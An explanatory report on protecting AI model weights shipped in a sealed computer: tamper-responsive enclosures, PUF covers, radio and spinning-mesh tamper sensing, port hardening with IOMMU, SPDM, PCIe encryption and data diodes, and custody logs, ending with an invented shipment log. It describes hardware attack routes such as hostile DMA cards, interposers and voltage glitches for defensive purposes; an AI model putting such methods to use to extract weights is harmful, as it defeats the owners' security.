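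A careful sender may withhold the key to the weights until the module arrives. The module still carries a secret that it may need to erase, a private key that identifies it. After arrival, the sender can encrypt the weights' key so that only the holder of this private key can decrypt it. If an intruder opens the enclosure in transit, the module erases its private key and can no longer prove its identity, even if the intruder reseals the case perfectly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes erasing a chip's signing key for the same reason.

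### IBM's coprocessors and the FIPS levels

IBM's cryptographic coprocessors, from the 4758 through the 4765 to the 4767, are the established example of this design. The 4767, a plug-in server card, combines a mesh with voltage and temperature sensors, according to *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021). The paper adds that IBM's modules are expensive because making them takes many intricate steps and intensive quality control. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, analysed the 4758 and found that it gave good protection against physical attack.

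Buyers usually judge such devices by FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. It defines four levels, and their physical requirements are roughly these:

| Level | What the hardware must have |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components, with no special protection against opening |
| 2 | An opaque case or coating that shows signs of tampering, such as seals on removable covers |
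| 3 | A strong case or hard resin, zeroization when somebody opens a cover or door, and protection or testing against extremes of temperature and voltage |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and zeroizes at once, and active protection against extremes of temperature and voltage and against deliberately induced faults |

These numbers have nothing to do with RAND's security levels, so a FIPS level 4 device doesn't automatically meet RAND's SL4.

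For a module in transit, the most important difference is between levels 3 and 4. Staat and colleagues give an example of each, both rated under the previous version of the standard. The HSM for Amazon's key management service has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case, a removable cover and a switch that triggers zeroization, while IBM's 4767 has level 4. A switch under the lid detects the lid being lifted, but a small hole through the side of the case may not trigger it, and an intruder with three days is more likely to look for a side without a switch than to lift the lid.

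Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a report on securing AI chips, counted four level 4 devices on sale in April 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. They knew of no public break of any of the four, although an older IBM coprocessor had been broken. The lack of public breaks is weak evidence that the devices are secure, because makers keep their designs secret and few outsiders test them. Petrie and Aarne think that state attackers could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they cannot estimate the cost per device. Public breaks of simpler products include a 2008 attack, recounted by Staat and colleagues, in which Saar Drimer and two colleagues got past the tamper protection of two payment terminals and exposed card data and PINs.

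One of these cards could guard the keys inside the sealed computer. This would be a cheap way to protect encrypted weights in transit, since the card is small and already on the market. However, its mesh covers only the card itself. Somebody could add a transmitter elsewhere in the computer without triggering the mesh, and the weights would lose the card's protection as soon as the processors loaded them.

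### Covers that need no battery

A battery adds weight to a transported module, it ages, and the protection ends when it runs out. A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need for a battery by deriving the key from the cover.

Vincent Immler and colleagues, working with Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, presented a design of this kind called B-TREPID in 2018. Its cover contains a fine mesh of electrodes. Small variations in manufacturing make the capacitance between the electrodes (their ability to store charge) differ from one cover to the next. When the device starts, a circuit under the cover checks for broken and shorted electrodes, then measures the capacitances and uses them to calculate the key that decrypts the software of the computer inside. When the device is off, the key does not exist anywhere, so an intruder cannot read it out. When the team drilled into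 the cover with a 0.3 mm drill, the capacitances shifted, the circuit could no longer derive the right key, and the data inside became unreadable.

*The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that the key from the cover normally decrypts other keys, which protect the data. A sender could therefore load new weights under a new key without replacing the cover. Capacitance also changes with temperature and other conditions, but the circuit must calculate exactly the same key every time, since a single wrong bit makes the key useless. Designers use error correction to remove small differences between measurements. The same paper describes the main difficulty as a dilemma over how much to correct. With too little correction, a cold module will not start, but too much may also remove the differences caused by a small hole in the cover.

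The lack of a battery is a great advantage on a 72-hour trip. A PUF cover may also recover better from cold than a battery-backed mesh. If key derivation fails because the module has just come out of a freezing van, the recipient can let it warm up and try again, unless the designer has added an irreversible response to a failed start. A mesh that has erased its key in the cold cannot recover it.

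The cover can't react while the power is off, though, and it doesn't record when somebody damaged it. Once the module is running, it may also react too slowly. Petrie and Aarne estimate that deriving the key could take seconds, while active sensors respond in about a millisecond. Once derived, the key also passes through ordinary wires and registers. They suggest combining the cover with active sensors. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also suggests this combination, in which a PUF enclosure would protect an AI chip while it is off and active measurements would take over after start-up.

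The cover would also have to be larger. Götte and Scheuermann point out that the design by Immler and colleagues covers a limited board area, leaves little height for components and needs expensive measuring electronics. In 2018 its developers had working prototypes but still had to work out how to manufacture the envelope in quantity.

### Radio waves inside the case

Staat and colleagues wanted to protect a whole server without wrapping it in foil. They put two antennas inside a metal case and sent radio waves from one to the other. The waves reflect off every surface, so the received signal depends on the exact arrangement of everything in the case. Opening the lid, moving a cable or inserting a needle changes the signal.

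Their system takes a reference measurement at hundreds of frequencies and then compares later measurements with it. If *a* is the signal strength at one frequency in the reference and *b* is the strength now, the difference at that frequency is

*d* = 1 − 2*ab* / (*a*² + *b*²)

*d* is 0 when the two are equal and approaches 1 when they are very different. If the signal has dropped to half its strength, *d* is 0.2. The system averages *d* over all frequencies and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold.

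In tests of the system, a robot lowered metal needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 mm thick once it was 16 mm deep. The team then moved to a working Dell server, with its fans running and its processors switching between idle and full load, and repeatedly inserted a 1 mm needle to a depth of 40 mm for ten days. The system first learned which frequencies fluctuated most in normal use, and ignored 30% of them. With laboratory equipment, it detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions without a false alarm. With radio chips costing less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108 positions.

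The results are impressive for such cheap parts, but they overstate the system's performance in two ways. The team set the threshold so that no normal measurement from the test would have caused an alarm. That shows how well the two kinds of measurement separate, but it doesn't predict how often a new server would raise a false alarm in its second month. The 117 positions were also all in the part of the server that the antennas covered well. The robot could reach 170 in total, and some of the others were in a region where the signal hardly changed. The system was also insensitive close to the walls. The team tested only metal objects and suggested testing plastic tools in future work.

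In a follow-up study, *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues, including Staat (2025), added a panel of 64 small reflectors to a desktop computer. The computer can switch each reflector between two states to change the path of the radio waves. The panel was partly meant to save bandwidth, since the first system used 7 GHz of spectrum and might break radio regulations. Without the panel, cutting the bandwidth to 20 MHz raised the share of missed needles from zero to 77% in one test.

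Their test with a fan shows that a threshold can fail when conditions change. With the fan off and the reflectors in random settings, the system missed 24% of needle insertions and raised no false alarms. With the fan on and the same threshold, 83% of normal measurements caused a false alarm. Raising the threshold to allow for the fan removed the false alarms, but the system then missed 77% of insertions. The team then searched for reflector settings that made the signal least sensitive to the fan. With these settings and a threshold that allowed for the fan, the system missed 23% of insertions and raised no false alarms.

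Secret reflector settings also make the signal harder to fake. In simulated attacks using false signals, the miss rate fell below 10% at the best frequencies. The prototype's measuring equipment was outside the computer, so a thief could have unplugged it. A shipped version would need all of its equipment inside the computer and powered by a battery. Staat and colleagues say the system must treat any loss of power as tampering.

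Radio sensing has one practical advantage over resin and foil. A technician can open the case, replace a failed part, close it and take a new reference measurement, but the sender has to trust the technician.

### A mesh that spins

Because a fine mesh is expensive and hard to make, Götte and Scheuermann proposed a coarse one, built from ordinary circuit boards, that rotates around the protected computer. An attacker would have to tamper with the mesh while it is moving or stop it first. A motion sensor on the mesh detects any attempt to slow it down.

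At 1,000 revolutions per minute, a point 10 cm from the axis experiences an acceleration of about 100 times that of gravity. The acceleration is *a* = *ω*²*r*, where *ω* is the speed of rotation in radians per second and *r* is the distance from the axis. Halving the speed therefore cuts the acceleration to a quarter, which even a cheap sensor can detect. The acceleration is also too high for a person to rotate with the mesh while working on it, so an attacker would need to build a robot.

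The two researchers built a proof of concept to test the motor, the power supply to the rotating part and the motion sensor. They concluded that a coarse mesh and an automotive sensor already offered a useful level of security. Their prototype had a weak spot where the shaft passes through the mesh. They accepted this to keep the design simple, but a product would have to fix it.

The mesh has to keep spinning during transport. Götte and Scheuermann assume that the motor uses 10 watts, so a 100 watt-hour laptop battery would last 10 hours. They estimate that a 48-hour courier trip needs the equivalent of 5 to 10 such batteries. The 72-hour trip would take 720 watt-hours, or at least eight batteries, before any allowance for cold or delays. The spinning part also resists tipping, like a gyroscope, so they suggest shipping the device upright on elastic mounts in a weighted box. The design is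 ingenious for a data centre but seems poorly suited to road transport.

### Cold, X-rays and a dropped box

A conventional mesh needs far less power. If its circuit draws 0.1 milliamps, which is an assumption and not a figure for any product, it would use 7.2 milliamp-hours in 72 hours, about 3% of a typical coin cell. The cell would last about three months at that rate, so it could run out if the module were held that long in a customs warehouse.

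Batteries deliver less power in the cold, and some memory chips keep their contents for longer after losing power. An attacker could chill a module to preserve its key, so designers include sensors that trigger zeroization at extreme temperatures. But an unheated cargo hold could also trigger them and erase the module's secrets in transit. The sender has to find out how cold the route gets and add insulation, or choose a wider temperature range and accept a greater risk of an attacker preserving the key.

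X-ray screening creates a similar conflict. The 4758 treats radiation as a sign of tampering, because radiation can also interfere with memory. An airport scanner might trigger such a sensor, depending on the scanner's dose and the sensor's threshold, but nobody appears to have published a test with an AI module. The sender should ask the HSM's maker beforehand whether the module can be scanned safely, or arrange for customs to inspect it in some other way.

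Vibration matters more for some sensors than for others. Götte and Scheuermann compare the 100 g at their rotating sensor with severe earthquakes, which rarely exceed 0.1 g, and with car crashes at 30 km/h, which start at around 10 g, so ordinary movement is unlikely to look like the sensor braking. A box that lands on concrete receives a much shorter and sharper shock, which their vibration dampers would have to absorb. For radio monitoring, a blow that shifts a loose cable could set off an alarm. Staat and colleagues varied the processor temperature by more than 20°C in their server but did not test transport. They acknowledged that a device in the supply chain would face greater extremes of temperature, as well as vibration, shocks and changes in humidity.

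Some of these problems would be easier to solve if the monitoring circuit could record a disturbance without erasing anything. It might raise a warning at a low threshold and erase the key only at a higher one. The recipient could then investigate a rough journey without losing the key every time, but a careful attacker could also do some tampering below the higher threshold without triggering erasure.

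### Getting the heat out

The enclosures with the best record are small and run cool. An AI accelerator is large and runs hot, and every opening for air or liquid cooling also gives an attacker a way in.

Götte and Scheuermann work through an example. Take a layer of heat-conducting resin 5 mm thick over a 5 cm square chip. Its thermal resistance is its thickness divided by its conductivity times its area:

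0.005 m / (1 W/(m·K) × 0.0025 m²) = 2 K/W

In other words, each watt of heat makes the chip 2 degrees hotter than the outside. If the chip can be at most 60 degrees hotter, it can produce 30 watts. A good processor cooler in direct contact with the chip achieves 0.1 K/W, which allows 600 watts. Heat already limits conventional HSMs. A top-range model from Thales makes 20,000 digital signatures a second, while a single laptop processor core using 2 watts made 36,000.

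Thirty watts is enough for a storage drive or one of the CHAMP cartridges, but an Nvidia B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne. Under the same 60-degree limit, it would need a thermal resistance of 0.05 K/W, which is one-fortieth of the resin's and half of the good cooler's.

Petrie and Aarne list several ways to let the heat out. A very thin enclosure could fit between the chip and its cooler. Air could pass through a block of metal foam that has no straight path to the inside, with radio measurements to detect any drilling. A liquid loop could stay inside the enclosure and pass its heat through the wall to a second loop outside. These three designs are only proposals. A rotating mesh, which lets air through its gaps, has been built as a prototype, but without a hot accelerator inside.

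*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists cooling and fast connections between chips as unsolved problems for tamper-responsive AI hardware. Both the heat and the connections have to cross the enclosure. A larger enclosure around a whole server or rack would avoid many of those crossings, but Petrie and Aarne warn that it has more surface to attack and more parts that can fail, and ideally nobody should open it for repairs.

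A sealed computer is easier to protect in transit because its processors are off and produce no heat. A sender worried only about the carrier can ship it in a thick cover that the recipient removes on arrival. If the sender also wants to keep the weights from the recipient, the enclosure has to stay closed while the accelerators run at full power, which makes cooling difficult again.

### Evidence or response?

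Much of the current thinking about enclosures for AI chips comes from a proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, which the UK research agency ARIA commissioned. Each AI chip would share a secure enclosure with a simpler "guarantee processor" that would monitor what the chip does, sign statements about it and, if the parties want, block uses that break an agreed rule. Rival states could then check each other's AI development without seeing the models. These checks depend on the enclosure, because an owner who could open it unnoticed could falsify the statements.

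Petrie and Aarne argue that the enclosure doesn't always have to respond to tampering. If the aim is to check how somebody has used the chips, tamper evidence is enough, because inspectors can visit later and a campaign to tamper with many chips would be hard to hide. Such an enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism, and could be monitored with the kinds of seals and round-the-clock cameras used in nuclear monitoring. But if the aim is to enforce a promise about future use, the hardware has to stop working before an intruder can bypass the rule, because an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the enclosure open and keep using the chips.

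The argument for relying on tamper evidence assumes that an attacker must open many devices. If an inspection has a 5% chance of noticing tampering on any one device, an attacker who opens 100 of them has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of being detected at least once, or about 99.4%. But a thief who wants the weights needs to open only one module, so the chance of detection stays at 5%. Better inspection would help the recipient learn of the theft but would not undo it.

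flexHEG's designers go further than erasing keys. Petrie and Aarne describe ways to disable the chip permanently, by sending a surge of voltage through it, changing thousands of tiny built-in fuses, or even using a small charge of heat-producing material. Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. Destroying the chip makes sense if the aim is to deny somebody computing power. It adds little for a module in transit, because the thief wants the weights, which are unreadable without the key. A false alarm would also destroy the accelerator, and a carrier may reasonably refuse to ship a module that contains a heat-producing charge.

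A less drastic option is to encrypt some software that the chip cannot run without and derive the key from a PUF in the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne warn that if all chips use the same software, a single leaked copy would let every disabled chip work again. Encrypted weights can avoid this problem if the sender uses a different key for each module.

None of this work has yet produced a secure enclosure for a large AI chip. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a flexHEG prototype that measured a chip's power consumption, but the enclosure was still a set of options. They hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* found little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. The newer radio and mesh research consists of laboratory tests against attacks that the designers chose.

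For the invented shipment, the choice depends on whether the weights' key travels in the module. If it does, only tamper response or a PUF cover can stop an intruder from reading it, because the recipient would find tamper evidence only after the key had been copied. If the key follows later by another route, an intruder who opens the case finds nothing readable, and the main dangers are altered software and an added device. Tamper evidence can be enough against those, as long as the recipient finds it before connecting the module or releasing the key. A small level 4 card for the keys and well-chosen seals on the rest of the computer would cover both cases with existing products, at least while the module is switched off.

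## How can the data ports be protected when the module must still connect?

A switched-off module could travel in a box with no openings, but to run a model it needs electricity and a way to receive questions and send answers. Each connection may let an attacker bypass the lid and its seals, as the cartridge port did on the voting machines. The sender therefore has to decide what every port does in transit and at the site.

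### Every way in or out

The table gives one reasonable arrangement for the sealed computer. "Absent" means the maker left the part out, "disabled" means the port is there but does not work, and "authenticated" means the port works only after whatever connects to it passes a cryptographic check.

| Way in or out | In transit | After installation |
|---|---|---|
| Network port | Disabled and covered | Authenticated; the only route for data |
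| Wi-Fi and Bluetooth | Absent | Absent |
| PCIe (the fast links between processors, accelerators and drives) | Disabled, inside the enclosure; spare slots absent | Authenticated and encrypted; spare slots absent |
| USB | Absent | Absent |
| Management controller | Disabled, with no network port of its own | Disabled, or authenticated for repairs |
| Debug pins | Disabled, inside the enclosure | Disabled; authenticated for repairs |
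| Power inlet | Covered | In use, with no data contacts |

The management controller, a small separate computer on a server's circuit board, is easy to overlook. Technicians use it to remotely restart the server, read its temperatures and replace its firmware (the built-in software that runs its parts). It keeps working while the main processors are off, as long as the server is plugged in, so a server that looks off may still accept commands.

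The power inlet needs protection because some connectors, such as USB-C, carry both power and data. Even a power-only cable gives an attacker some influence over the module. Petrie and Aarne note that a well-timed voltage disturbance can make an unprotected chip accept firmware its maker never signed. Regulating the voltage inside the enclosure makes this attack harder.

Leaving a port out is safer than disabling it, because changing the settings can't restore a missing port. An attacker would have to open the enclosure and solder on a connector. Many computers also have spare slots that buyers overlook. Petrie and Aarne mention that the trays of one large Nvidia system have eight slots for PCIe drives, some of which may be empty.

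### Why "tamper-proof port" says too much

A port blocker is a plug that fills the socket and needs a key or special tool to remove. A cover blocks the socket from outside, often with a seal across it. Either stops someone from plugging in a device by accident, and a seal can show that somebody was careless. But an intruder can remove a cover and put it back, as Johnston's team did with seals. An intact cover also doesn't show whether the port behind it is switched on, or what was plugged in before the cover was fitted.

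NERC sets reliability standards for North America's electricity grid. Its *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-007-7* (2024) accepts three ways to protect a physical port: disabling it in the device's settings, marking it with signs or tamper tape, and blocking it with a removable lock. According to the document, port protection is not meant to keep intruders out. Its example is an authorised employee who wants to charge a possibly infected smartphone from a control-room computer. That risk is realistic at the receiving site, where staff will be near the module for months, and a port cover costs very little. A cover offers much less protection against a driver who has the module for 72 hours.

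Sellers describe security less carefully. Kumar Addepalli, Jyothi and Poojari (2020) promise "iron clad trust and security" in their patent application, *Systems And Methods Of Security For Trusted Artificial Intelligence Hardware Processing*, although they also expect attacks through the network, storage, processor and memory connections. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that looks after digital assets, that hardware enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access". Yet NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attack among the threats its confidential computing does not protect against. A more useful description of a port's protection would state which attacker it should stop, for how long, and what an inspector would find afterwards.

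### What a device can reach once it is plugged in

Through direct memory access (DMA), a PCIe card can read and write the computer's main memory by itself, whereas a keyboard sends key presses for the processor to handle. AI hardware depends on DMA because the processor would have little time for other work if it had to copy every byte of the weights.

An attacker can also use DMA to steal data. A full-width PCIe 5.0 slot carries up to about 64 GB/s in each direction. If all the decrypted weights were in main memory, a hostile card with unrestricted access could in principle read the full terabyte in about 16 seconds. The card might instead read only a 32-byte key from the same memory, which would let the attacker decrypt a copy of the drive later.

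The usual defence is an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), a circuit between the devices and the memory that has a table of the addresses each device may use. If the operating system gives a network card 2 MB for incoming data, the IOMMU blocks the card's requests for any other memory.

This limits the damage but does not identify the card. The IOMMU recognises a device by its address on the PCIe bus, so a counterfeit in the same slot gets the same permissions as the original. It also protects nothing until the firmware or operating system switches it on, so a card that an intruder added in transit may be able to act when the recipient powers on the module, before the protection starts.

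CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in UEFI firmware modules prevents IOMMU initialization on some UEFI-based motherboards* (December 2025) describes start-up firmware that reported DMA protection as active when it had not set up the IOMMU properly. Until the operating system's own defences loaded, a hostile PCIe card could read or change memory, and so alter the software that was about to start. The flaw affected some motherboards from ASRock, ASUS, Gigabyte and MSI. Supermicro said its firmware was unaffected, and the status of Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo was still unknown when the centre last updated its notice. Anyone building a sealed computer from ordinary parts should therefore test the protection with a real PCIe card before sealing the case, because the settings menu may wrongly show it as active.

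Other devices can sometimes directly access an accelerator's own memory too. Petrie and Aarne point out that Nvidia supports such access by third-party devices, and they considered using it to monitor AI workloads. Nvidia's confidential computing mode currently blocks this access. A sender who wants to protect the weights should leave that mode on, even though it prevents this kind of monitoring.

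### How a card proves its identity

To tell the original card from a counterfeit, the computer can use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard set of messages for checking hardware components. An industry association published the current version as DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), and SPDM became an international standard with ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). A full exchange between the computer (the host) and a card goes roughly like this:

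1. The two sides agree on a protocol version and on which cryptographic methods to use.
2. The card sends its certificate, a document in which the manufacturer has signed the card's public key. The host checks the signature.
3. The host sends a nonce, a random number used once. The card signs a record of the exchange, including the nonce, with its private key.
4. The host asks for measurements, which are hashes of the card's firmware and settings, and the card signs these too.
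5. Both sides agree on fresh secret keys for an encrypted session. If the host has a certificate, the card can check it in the same way.

Presentation slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022), a meeting of Linux developers, also separate the challenge, which establishes identity, from the later request for measurements. The checks on arrival cover what those measurements establish about the software.

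Step 3 shows that something with the right private key has just answered, because a recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong nonce. The CHAMP handshake is far weaker, since it identifies only a type of cartridge. But if the host checks only that the certificate comes from the right manufacturer, an intruder could still swap the card for another genuine one, perhaps with altered settings. To rule this out, the sender has to record the certificate of each card in the module and give the host that list.

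The host also cannot tell whether the answer came directly from the card. An interposer, a small board between the card and its slot, could relay every message unchanged. The genuine card would pass the identity check, and the interposer could then capture the weights as they passed through it.

Not all products support every step. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands supported by a set of its network devices. These devices use version 1.1 of the protocol, three versions behind the latest. The commands cover steps 1 to 4, with signed measurements, but not setting up an encrypted session or checking the host's certificate. A sender who reads "supports SPDM" in a brochure should ask which commands that includes.

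### Encrypting the link

PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protects data from the interposer by encrypting it as it leaves one device and decrypting it on arrival at the other, using keys that the board in between does not have. According to Synopsys' *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL*, the designers had in mind attackers with laboratory equipment for reading signals, as well as interposers and compromised PCIe switches (chips that route traffic between several devices).

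According to SemiWiki, the devices open a secure SPDM connection, exchange the encryption keys over it, and then turn IDE on. The sending device then encrypts the contents of each packet with AES-GCM, which also produces a MAC. If a packet's MAC is wrong, the receiving device can mark the whole stream of packets as insecure. The key is 256 bits long. The MAC is 96 bits long, so a randomly guessed MAC would be correct about once in 8 × 10²⁸ attempts.

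IDE can protect data with link streams or selective streams. A link stream protects a single hop, so a switch along the way decrypts the data and encrypts it again, and the host has to trust the switch. A selective stream keeps the data encrypted through the switch. The sealed computer should use selective streams between its processor and accelerators unless the switch is as well protected as they are.

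If IDE works as intended, someone with a probe on the cable cannot read the weights, the questions or the answers, or change them unnoticed. But a switch has to know where to send each packet, so part of the packet's header stays readable. The chip-design company Cadence describes an option that encrypts some of the header, such as part of the memory address, and leaves the routing information unencrypted. An observer can still see which devices are communicating, when, and how much they send. A transfer of about a terabyte from the drives to the accelerators would reveal the model's size and that it was loading. That is a small leak for most senders, though a developer might prefer to keep a model's size secret.

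CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerabilities identified in PCIe Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) protocol specification* (2025) describes three gaps in the IDE specification itself. Under certain conditions, an attacker on the link could reorder or inject packets so that a device accepted out-of-date or incorrect data. An accelerator might then compute with the wrong data without any software detecting the error. Intel and AMD listed their products as affected, and Nvidia said its own were not. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* rates the severity of the first gap at 1.8 out of 10, partly because exploiting it takes considerable access and effort. The score allows for a limited loss of both confidentiality and integrity. That rating seems fair for a guarded data centre, but it is less reassuring for a module in transit, because an intruder may have had three days alone with it.

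Systems without IDE can get some of the same protection by encrypting the weights before they cross the PCIe link. In the design that Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes, the processor encrypts the weights and the accelerator decrypts them only inside a protected region of its memory.

Both SPDM and IDE work between parts inside the sealed computer, or between a plug-in cartridge and its host. The sealed computer connects to the recipient's servers over an ordinary network cable, usually protected with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. TLS also uses certificates, fresh keys and encrypted packets, and it too leaves the addresses, timing and volume of traffic visible. The module should present its own certificate and require one from the recipient's server, so that a thief who steals the module cannot query it.

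### Who can unlock the debug pins?

Most complex chips have a few pins, usually following the JTAG standard, through which an engineer can stop the processor, read its memory and load test programs. Factories need these pins to test chips, but an attacker who can use them may be able to read a key from a running chip, even if the other ports are encrypted.

The most thorough lock is a fuse, a tiny connection inside the chip that the maker permanently breaks after testing. Nobody can then use the pins, including the maker, who loses the best way to find out why a chip has failed. Many makers therefore choose a lock they can open. To open it, an engineer must sign a nonce from the chip with an unlocking key. In a good design, the signed permission includes the chip's serial number, so it works only on that chip, and the chip erases its secrets before unlocking.

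Whoever holds the unlocking key can open the chip. The holder is usually the chip's manufacturer, sometimes the computer's, and often neither the sender nor the recipient. A sealed computer contains many such chips, from several suppliers, in its accelerators, drives, network card and management controller. The sender has to ask each supplier who holds the key and whether one key opens a whole product line. If the sender and recipient distrust each other, it would be better to require signatures from both before any chip unlocks.

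Blocking debugging software does not lock the pins. Nvidia's confidential computing stops a server's operator from attaching ordinary debugging tools to a protected program, but it does not protect against someone who opens the case and uses a probe.

### One-way connections

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. It commonly uses an optical fibre with a light source on the sending side and a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source on that fibre, so no software fault or stolen password can send anything back along it. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, notes in its security manual that incoming and outgoing data then need separate paths, which makes it much harder for an attacker to break in and take data out by the same route.

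The drawback is that the sender gets no confirmation that anything arrived. In ordinary network transfers, the receiver acknowledges what it gets and the sender resends whatever is missing. If a site sends a replacement terabyte of weights through a diode in 1,500-byte packets, it sends about 667 million of them. At a loss rate of one in a million, about 667 packets will be missing without the sender knowing. Sending everything twice reduces the chance of any gap to about 0.07% if losses are independent, but losses tend to come in bursts, so real systems add error-correcting data and spread it across the transmission.

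A module must send out its answers, and its weights could leave by the same route. To avoid this, Srinivasan and Vasu (2026) propose, in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, a terminal that runs its model locally and only receives data, either by broadcast or through a data diode. It gets its session keys over a separate optical channel. They argue formally that this reduces the possible attacks, under their own assumptions about the attacker, and have filed a provisional patent application on the design. The design suits a single user at a terminal better than a module that serves a whole site.

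For a shared module, a slow outgoing path is a practical compromise. At 1 kbit/s, enough for about 20 words a second, stealing the terabyte would take more than 250 years. Serving a thousand users at that speed would require 1 Mbit/s, which would cut the time to about 93 days. The protection therefore weakens as the module serves more users, and at 1 Mbit/s somebody would have to notice the theft within three months to stop it from finishing.

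### RAND's design for a secure data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) applies these ideas in a proposal for purpose-built sites that only run models, with protection meant to reach SL5, the top of RAND's scale. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts connected by diodes. Messages between the parts use formally verified protocols, which means that engineers have proved mathematically that the protocols meet a specification. Each component has only the features it needs.

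RAND says operators could build such a site today with proven technology, but also urges them to begin detailed designs and prototypes, so the evidence for the whole system is still theoretical. RAND recommends the approach for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make it unsuitable for most other users.

In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Steve Comer of RAND and the security consultant William Young (2026) describe listing the steps a secure data center must perform, then cutting every step and feature it could do without. They chose a design with custom equipment, no networking, few physical inputs, hardly any staff on site and a tolerance for delays. They concluded that adding controls to general-purpose equipment has "limited upside". That counts against the easiest way to make a model module, which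 is to buy a normal server and cover its ports.

Much of this would work in a sealed computer. Its maker could put a small processor behind the network port to check incoming questions, and keep the weights in a separate part that never connects to the network. The software could stay unchanged during the trip, and diodes are small enough to fit inside the case.

RAND's facility, however, can rely on walls and restricted access, whereas a module spends three days with a carrier. A diode outside the case would be useless, because a thief could unplug it and connect directly to the port. A diode inside the case protects the port only as well as the enclosure resists being opened. Unlike a data centre, which can keep spare machines and accept delays, the isolated site may have only one module and need it urgently.

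### Every missing port is a missing repair tool

People also use ports to find and fix faults. Without the management controller, a technician cannot see that a fan has failed or restart a frozen machine from another room. Without debug access, engineers may never learn why a chip failed on its first day. The controller may also help with security. OpenBMC, an open-source project for controller software, has a design in which the controller runs SPDM checks on the server's other devices.

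Diodes limit repairs in a similar way. A module with only an outgoing diode can send error reports but cannot receive a fix. If it has only an incoming diode, the site can install a fix but will not learn through that link whether it worked. OPSWAT's *Sending Logs, Alerts, and Telemetry Through a Data Diode* recommends the outgoing kind for old industrial systems. OPSWAT sells such products, but its reasoning is sound, since operators who isolate a machine without being able to see its state may miss an attack.

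An isolated module still needs security updates. NERC requires power companies to manage security patches even for standalone systems, because somebody can still bring in malicious code, on purpose or by accident. The companies have 35 days to assess each new patch, and can then either install it or document another way to reduce the risk. Both flaws from December 2025 needed new firmware, so a module sealed that November with no way to update it would still have them.

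Accepting updates through the one authenticated network port is a better compromise than shipping a new module for each update, which on a 35-day cycle would mean about ten extra shipments a year, each with the same risks as the first. The module should accept an update only if the sender has signed it and it is newer than the installed version. The recipient may also want the right to approve updates, since a signed update could change what the module does with the recipient's questions.

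Hardware faults are harder to handle. Petrie and Aarne's goals for flexHEG include either allowing regular maintenance or tolerating partial failure. Tolerating partial failure is probably easier for a module at a remote site. A maker could include a spare accelerator, drive and fan that the module can switch to without anyone opening the case. Once the spares run out, further repairs will require opening the case, which erases the keys, so the two sides need to agree before dispatch who may open it and how the module gets new keys.

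## What should the audit trail record, and why should anyone believe it?

There should be a record whenever someone opens the case for a repair or hands the module to someone else. A shipment needs both a chain of custody and an electronic log. People keep the chain of custody, recording who held the module, when, and its condition at each handover. The log covers what the module's own electronics detect, such as power, cables in its ports, alarms from tamper sensors, failed logins and uses of its secret keys. The module's battery-powered monitoring circuit has to write this log because the main processors are off during the trip.

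For the invented shipment, the custody record might look like this, with all times in UTC:

| Time | Event | Signed by | Seals 4471 and 4472 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 07:15 | Sender closes the case, fits the seals and photographs them | Packer, second employee | New |
| Mon 08:00 | Carrier collects the module | Packer, driver A | Intact |
| Tue 18:30 | Module goes into a locked depot | Driver A, depot clerk | Intact |
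| Wed 14:00 | Module leaves the depot | Depot clerk, driver B | Intact |
| Thu 08:00 | Module reaches the site | Driver B, recipient's inspector | Intact, match the photographs |

The module's log has 60 entries, most of them temperature readings and short stops. These are the ones that matter:

| Entry | Module's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mon 07:15 | Log opens, case closed, all sensors normal |
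| 2 | Mon 07:16 | Identity key signs the start of the log |
| 5 | Mon 08:02 | Movement starts |
| 36 | Tue 18:24 | Movement stops |
| 37 | Wed 02:17 | Movement for four minutes |
| 38 | Wed 02:26 | Mains power connected |
| 39 | Wed 02:29 | Cable in network port, port stays disabled |
| 40 | Wed 02:30 | Main processors try to start, start-up blocked |
| 41 | Wed 02:41 | Mains power disconnected |
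| 42 | Wed 14:04 | Movement starts |
| 59 | Thu 08:20 | Recipient's login fails once, then succeeds |
| 60 | Thu 08:30 | Log closes with 60 entries |

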